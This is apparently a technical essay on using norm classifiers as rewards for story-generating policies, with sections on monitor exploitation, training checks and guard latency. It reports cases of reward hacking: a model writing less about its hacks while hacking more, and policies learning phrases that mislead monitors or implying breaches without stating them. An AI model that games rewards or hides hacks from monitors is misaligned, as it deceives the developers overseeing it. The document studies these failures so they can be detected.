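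A classifier's accuracy before a policy is trained against it does not show how easily the policy can exploit it. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were right 90% or 70% of the time, with random mistakes. These suppressed cheating as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. A policy can learn which phrases mislead a particular monitor, whereas random mistakes have no pattern to learn. A context-aware classifier could therefore make fewer mistakes on human-written stories than one that scores sentences in isolation and still be a worse reward, if a stock phrase of permission reliably triggers its mistakes.

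### Training on what a model writes about its shortcuts

Training on a model's text can also change what the model mentions without improving what it does. An example comes from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). To estimate the effect of training on a model's written reasoning, the notes it produces before its answer, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model.

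During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed ones fell by only about 10%. The 61% figure would then greatly overstate the decline in open hacking. The two measures can differ because a model may still acknowledge a hack while using fewer of the telltale words.

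In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the training pressure on the reasoning made the model write less about its hacks. The comparison doesn't show that the pressure caused the 26% rise in hacking, because a model can learn to exploit a faulty reward whether or not its reasoning affects that reward.

The parallel with norm classifiers is closest for systems that act as well as write, such as the game-playing agents trained by Al Nahian and colleagues. Such a system could learn to describe a violent action mildly and perform it anyway. A story consists only of text, so a breach cannot happen entirely outside the text. But the policy can imply a breach between two sentences without stating it, as in "The guest sat down to his soup. By morning the doctor had gone, and she washed the bowl twice." Even a context-aware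 classifier might not infer what happened. The idea that training on norm scores encourages writing like this is again a conjecture.

### Checks during training

The most direct check is for people to read whole passages, including the prompt, and mark the breaches. They should read a random sample of passages that the classifier has passed, because it can miss a breach that the policy has spread over several sentences or excused convincingly. If the share of those passages with breaches rose from 2% early in training to 8% later, samples of about 205 passages at each point would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% significance level. Splitting and merging can raise the reward of passages that the classifier still flags, so readers should also count the breaches in each of a sample of those. They should also judge whether each passage is still a proper story, since a policy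 could avoid breaches by writing only about the weather.

A second classifier that isn't used in the reward can score far more text than people can. If it keeps finding as many breaches while the training classifier finds fewer, the policy is probably exploiting the training classifier. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence, because both can make the same mistakes. In three of the runs by Wong and colleagues, the accuracy of the judge used in training dropped by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training dropped by 30% to 34%. The second classifier should therefore differ substantially from the first. If the reward is based on isolated sentences, a second classifier that reads the whole passage would be sensible. If the reward is context-aware, a classifier that scores sentences in isolation can help find acts that the first may have accepted too easily because of their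 context.

Developers should also plot the number of sentences per passage, the number of words per sentence and the total length throughout training. More sentences at the same total length suggest splitting, longer sentences suggest merging, and a growing share of nearly empty outputs suggests that the policy is avoiding events. These changes can be innocent. To check, a developer can split or merge sentences in a finished passage without changing the events, then score it again. If the reward changes much, the policy can exploit how the text is divided into sentences. For a context-aware classifier, the developer can remove an apparent excuse and ask readers whether it should have changed the verdict.

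These counts need to run after every round because failures can develop quickly. Cheng and colleagues doubled the step scores in one run. Long, repetitive answers that the checker accepted as correct first appeared at round 361, and training collapsed by round 365. They saved a copy of the model only every 50 rounds.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a more formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Developers could perhaps use it to test whether a norm reward itself favours short sentences or excuses, before either becomes widespread.

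A check can lose its value once it becomes part of the reward. Cheng and colleagues withheld the reward from answers that a program identified as repetitive. The policy learned to repeat itself in different words, which the program did not detect, and training still collapsed. Developers should therefore keep at least one classifier and some of the human ratings out of training.

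## What reading the context costs in computation and delay

Reading the context can make a classifier more accurate, but it gives the classifier more text to process. The extra computation and delay depend mainly on whether the classifier has to reprocess the earlier sentences each time the policy adds a new one.

### Counting the tokens

Suppose the policy writes 160 tokens in 16 chunks of 10 tokens, each about the length of a short sentence. An isolated-sentence classifier reads every chunk once, or 160 tokens in all. A context-aware classifier that rereads the whole text after each chunk reads

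10 + 20 + 30 + … + 160 = 1,360 tokens,

which is 8.5 times as many. With *n* equal chunks the ratio is (*n* + 1)/2, so for a story of 200 sentences it is about 100.

A left-to-right classifier can avoid the rereading by storing the lists of numbers it computes for each token and uses to process later ones. A token's numbers depend only on that token and the ones before it, so new text doesn't change them. The classifier then has to process only the new chunk, which brings the total back to 160 tokens. Storage saves even more computation when the classifier also has to read a long prompt.

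| Classifier | Tokens read, no prompt | Tokens read, 500-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated-sentence | 160 | 160 |
| Context-aware, rereads everything | 1,360 | 9,360 |
| Context-aware, stores its earlier work | 160 | 660 |

A left-to-right classifier with context does slightly more work than a sentence-level one to read the same number of tokens, because it compares each token with all the earlier ones in the text, not just those in the same sentence. Here that takes 12,880 comparisons instead of 880. These are a small part of the computation in a text this short, but a larger part in a novel. The stored numbers also take up memory.

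### Why storing earlier work rules out looking ahead

BERT and similar classifiers compute the numbers for each token from the text both before and after it. Adding "The name on the first page was her sister's" after "She read the diary" therefore changes the numbers for "diary" and every other token. The stored numbers are then out of date, so the classifier has to process the whole text again.

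*Mirage* (2026) explains that even a left-to-right model can reuse its earlier computation only if the new input starts with exactly the same tokens as the old one. A developer who limits the context to the last 20 sentences loses this benefit, because the input starts at a different sentence each time. A short window can also leave out relevant context. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) makes a similar point about simple pattern-matching filters, where a pattern can begin before the window and end inside it, however long the window is.

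Frost's measurements also show that storing a filter's progress isn't always faster than rescanning the text. On 16,384 characters arriving 64 at a time, the filter that stored its progress took 30.2 milliseconds (ms) and one that rescanned everything took 96.6 ms. With 512 characters at a time, there were far fewer rescans, and the rescanning filter took 12.4 ms, compared with 29.4 ms for the one that stored its progress.

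Giving up the ability to look ahead can reduce accuracy. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) finds that models that look both ways do better on a standard classification task than left-to-right models of the same size. In *Towards Incremental Transformers*, Kahardipraja, Madureira and Schlangen (2021) measured speed and accuracy in small models that updated their output after every word. A left-to-right model that kept a running summary of the text was 14.5 times as fast as a standard model that reread everything. On one sentiment test, the faster model was 80.3% accurate and the standard model 86.0%, but on another the two were almost equal. Letting the faster model wait for two more words before answering raised its accuracy on the first test to 82.7%.

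A classifier that uses later sentences as context can still label every sentence in a single reading of the finished passage, as the factuality scorer of Wu and colleagues does. This means reading only 160 tokens, but the labels can't replace scores for the text so far, which are needed to calculate difference rewards.

### Checking text while a user waits

The best measurements of checking text in small pieces come from moderation, where a second model checks a chatbot's answer before the user sees it. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to do this. After each chunk of the answer, the model reads the user's request and the whole answer so far, then labels the answer safe, uncertain or unsafe. Chunks can end at commas as well as full stops, so they average about 10 tokens.

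When all the models read complete answers, SentGuard had an average F1 of 88.7% on five benchmarks, and the next-best model had 88.5%. The lead comes from the benchmark that Yu and colleagues built themselves. On the other four, SentGuard averaged 86.2% and the same model averaged 86.8%. Learning to judge partial answers therefore seems to have reduced accuracy on complete ones little, if at all.

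On partial answers, SentGuard detected 90.5% of the unsafe ones within two chunks and wrongly flagged 7.4% of the safe ones at some point. On one benchmark, training only on complete answers reduced the share of unsafe answers detected within two chunks from 89% to 61%. Yu and colleagues didn't test a version that reads each chunk alone, so these results don't show how much the context helped.

Yu and colleagues give formulas for the total time an answer takes when the guard never stops it. In these formulas, *N* is the number of tokens, *M* is the number of chunks, *v* is the number of tokens the chatbot writes per second and *D* is the time for one check.

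Check once at the end: *N*/*v* + *D*

Pause after each chunk: *N*/*v* + *M* · *D*

Check in parallel: *N*/*v* + (*M* − 1) · max(0, *D* − *N*/(*M* · *v*)) + *D*

In the parallel version, the chatbot writes the next chunk while the guard checks the previous one, so a check adds delay only if it takes longer than writing a chunk. No writing happens during the final check, which is why *D* appears at the end. SentGuard takes 36 ms per check on average. At 50 tokens a second, writing 160 tokens takes 3.2 seconds, and the formulas give the following times.

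| Method | Total time | Wait for the first checked text | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check once at the end | 3.24 s | 3.24 s | 1 |
| Pause after each chunk | 3.78 s | 0.24 s | 16 |
| Check in parallel | 3.24 s | 0.24 s | 16 |

Parallel checking takes no longer than a single check at the end, and the user can start reading three seconds earlier, because a chunk takes 200 ms to write and only 36 ms to check. The guard would fall behind only if the chatbot wrote more than about 278 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the formula gives a total delay of 107 ms, close to the 102.5 ms that Yu and colleagues report.

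These estimates come from replayed answers, not a live service. They use 36 ms for every check, although a guard that rereads the text would slow down as the answer grew. They also assume that the guard doesn't compete with the chatbot for processor time. The 36 ms figure is plausible, since *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports median times of 19 to 25 ms for a guard that answers with a single token and caches its computation for the instructions shared by every check.

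### Why training is different

No user is waiting during training, so speed is measured by how many outputs the system can process per hour. Parallel checking reduces the delay a user notices, but not the amount of computation the guard needs. Sixteen checks of 36 ms each take 576 ms of computation per output, compared with 36 ms for one check. If one processor runs the checks one at a time, a million outputs take 160 hours instead of 10.

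The text is complete before the algorithm uses the scores, so a left-to-right classifier that outputs a number can read the passage once and give a score at the end of every sentence, each based only on the text up to that point. It reads 160 tokens, the same as a response-level reward model. In *FoRAG* (2024), which trains models to write long answers to questions, scoring the parts of each answer one after another made training take 67.7% longer than using a single score. According to the paper, scoring all the sentences in one pass should make the extra time insignificant.

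Scoring usually takes a small part of training time. *RLHFSpec* (2025) reports that generating text takes more than 68% of it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives rough figures for a model with 70 billion parameters: scoring takes 5 to 8 seconds of a training step that lasts 50 to 75. At the midpoints of those ranges, a classifier that took 8.5 times as long would lengthen the step from about 63 seconds to 111. Rereading every prefix could therefore nearly double training time, whereas a single pass would barely change it.

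Scoring speed also depends on how developers group texts. Programs often score texts in batches and pad the shorter ones to a common length. Pulipaka, Katta and Peddireddy (2026), in *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?*, timed two reward models on one laptop. On its graphics processor, one of the models scored 10 texts a second in padded batches of eight, and 54 a second when texts of similar length were grouped together. Rereading makes padding especially wasteful, because the same passage produces 16 inputs ranging from 10 to 160 tokens. Padding them all to the longest raises the total from 1,360 tokens to 2,560.

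Checking text during generation can also save computation. SentGuard flagged unsafe answers after 5% to 27% of their text, depending on the benchmark. Developers could end a training passage at its first breach instead of generating the rest. But this would be a mistake for stories that explain an act afterwards, because the passage would stop before the explanation.

### Forecasting harm from partial text

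A guard can also estimate how harmful the rest of an answer is likely to be. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a guard called StreamGuard to do this. For each partial answer in the training data, four language models wrote four continuations each. An existing safety classifier scored the 16 completed answers, and the average score became the target for the partial one. The partial answer "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, but it gets a high score because most continuations would be harmful.

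StreamGuard averaged an F1 of 81.9% on six benchmarks, compared with 80.4% for a guard of the same size that looks for the point where an answer has become harmful. The best guards that read the complete answer scored 83.6%, so judging early still reduced accuracy somewhat.

StreamGuard stores its computation for earlier tokens and makes a decision after every new one. Each decision takes 2.4 to 9.5 ms, depending on the size of the guard. The largest version takes almost as long per token as an 8-billion-parameter chatbot, which needs 9.8 ms. Running the two in parallel would hide the delay from a user but nearly double the computation. The same guard takes less than a tenth as long per token as a 70-billion-parameter chatbot, which needs 99 ms.

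A forecast used as a reward for stories could penalize sentences that break no norm. The guest's warning about his allergy, for example, is harmless but makes a poisoning more likely. If training added up the forecasts, the policy would learn to avoid such warnings. Difference rewards would largely prevent this because their total depends on the final score, which StreamGuard learns from the label of the complete answer.

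Forecasts also depend on which model generates the continuations. StreamGuard flagged 93.8% of unsafe answers by the end of the first unsafe sentence when one Llama model generated all the continuations, and 85.9% when a Qwen model did. Training changes what a policy is likely to write next, so a forecast based on the original policy would gradually become less accurate.

### Whether the evidence is in the response

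Reading the context would hardly justify the added computation and delay if harmful text could usually be recognized without it. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) argues that the evidence of harm is usually in the response itself, so a guard doesn't need to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Na's guard, ResponseGuard, takes 67.6 ms per verdict, while a guard that reasons first takes about 10 seconds. The reasoning guard also had a slightly lower average F1 on harmful responses, 76.6% compared with 77.3%.

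This is good evidence against the extra computation and delay of written reasoning in that setting. We can't conclude much from it about isolated-sentence classifiers, because ResponseGuard reads the user's request and all of the response so far, and Na didn't test it without them. A classifier that reads only the sentence that completes the harm can miss evidence earlier in the response, such as a warning about an allergy nine sentences before.

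The benchmarks also support Na's view more than fiction would. Harmful answers to users' requests often contain dangerous instructions or abuse, which a reader can recognize without knowing much about the request. Of the harmful answers ResponseGuard caught, it stopped half within roughly the first 7% of the text. A story, however, may establish what makes an act wrong long before the act itself. A request can matter too. Baheti and colleagues studied chatbot replies that were offensive only because they agreed with an insult.

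Frequent checking also gives a guard more chances to be wrong. At the setting Na used for live checking, ResponseGuard interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers. A false-alarm rate of 2% per check would interrupt about the same share over 16 independent checks. In training, a false alarm does not have to end the passage, and with difference rewards, the next sentence's reward cancels the penalty if the classifier's error does not persist.

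### Using context only where it matters

Since many sentences don't need context, a developer could score every sentence in isolation and send only the doubtful ones to a context-aware classifier. If the second classifier rereads the text, a check costs 8.5 times as much as an isolated one on average. Sending it 10% of the sentences, spread evenly through the text, brings the total to

1 + 0.10 × 8.5 = 1.85

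times the cost of isolated scoring. This is less than a quarter of the cost of using context everywhere. If a separate model of the same size chooses the sentences, the total rises to 2.85.

Choosing the right 10% is difficult. Na suggests sending on the cases where a guard has low confidence. Leaving out the half of its cases with the lowest confidence cut ResponseGuard's error rate from 17.2% to 5.5%. But an isolated-sentence classifier may be very confident that stirring peanut butter into soup is harmless, and selecting by low confidence would then miss a case that needs the context. *SafeRoute* (2025) trains a separate model to recognize cases that a small guard gets wrong and a larger one gets right. Developers could train a similar model on sentences that only a context-aware classifier gets right, though they would need labels from people who had read the context, which are slow to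 collect.

The predictor of context sensitivity that Xenos and colleagues trained on news comments suggests how well this might work. Its ROC AUC was 80.46%, and the area under its precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, was 42.01%. A random ranking scored about 13% on the second measure, because about 13% of the comments counted as context-sensitive. That share is higher than the 5% whose yes-or-no label changed, because smaller changes in the ratings also counted. Of the 250 comments the predictor ranked highest, 99 were context-sensitive, which is fewer than half but more than the 43 in a random 250.

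The next table uses these figures to estimate roughly what selective scoring would miss. It assumes that the predictor's scores for the two kinds of comment follow bell curves of equal width, spaced to match the ROC AUC. This would give a precision-recall area of about 43%, close to the real one. The table does not count running the predictor itself.

| Share sent to the context-aware classifier | Context-sensitive comments caught | Cost compared with isolated scoring |
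|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37% | 1.85 |
| 25% | 63% | 3.1 |
| 50% | 86% | 5.25 |
| All, with no isolated scoring | 100% | 8.5 |

At a cost of 1.85, nearly two-thirds of the context-sensitive comments would still be scored without context. Scoring most of them with context would remove much of the saving.

The predictor may do worse on hidden breaches, which seem worse in context, like the sentence about peanut butter. Xenos and colleagues calculated the two areas by counting a comment as context-sensitive only if the parent made it seem milder, so they measure only how well the predictor finds possible false alarms, such as the surgery sentence.

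Selective scoring also saves much less if the context-aware classifier can store and reuse its computation from earlier sentences. If that classifier is no larger than the isolated one, it can read the whole passage with about the same computation, so there is no reason to score sentences in isolation. If it is much larger, using it less often could help, but it can't judge the twelfth sentence without reading the first eleven. With 16 sentences and a 10% chance of sending each one to the larger classifier, that classifier would read about 54% of the text on average. If it needs ten times as much computation per token, the total is 6.4 times that of isolated scoring, compared with 10 times for using the larger classifier throughout.

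A policy might also learn to write breaches that the predictor doesn't pass on. To check whether the number of missed breaches grows during training, developers could send an extra 2% of sentences, chosen at random, to the context-aware classifier. If that classifier rereads the text, this adds only 0.17 to the 1.85.
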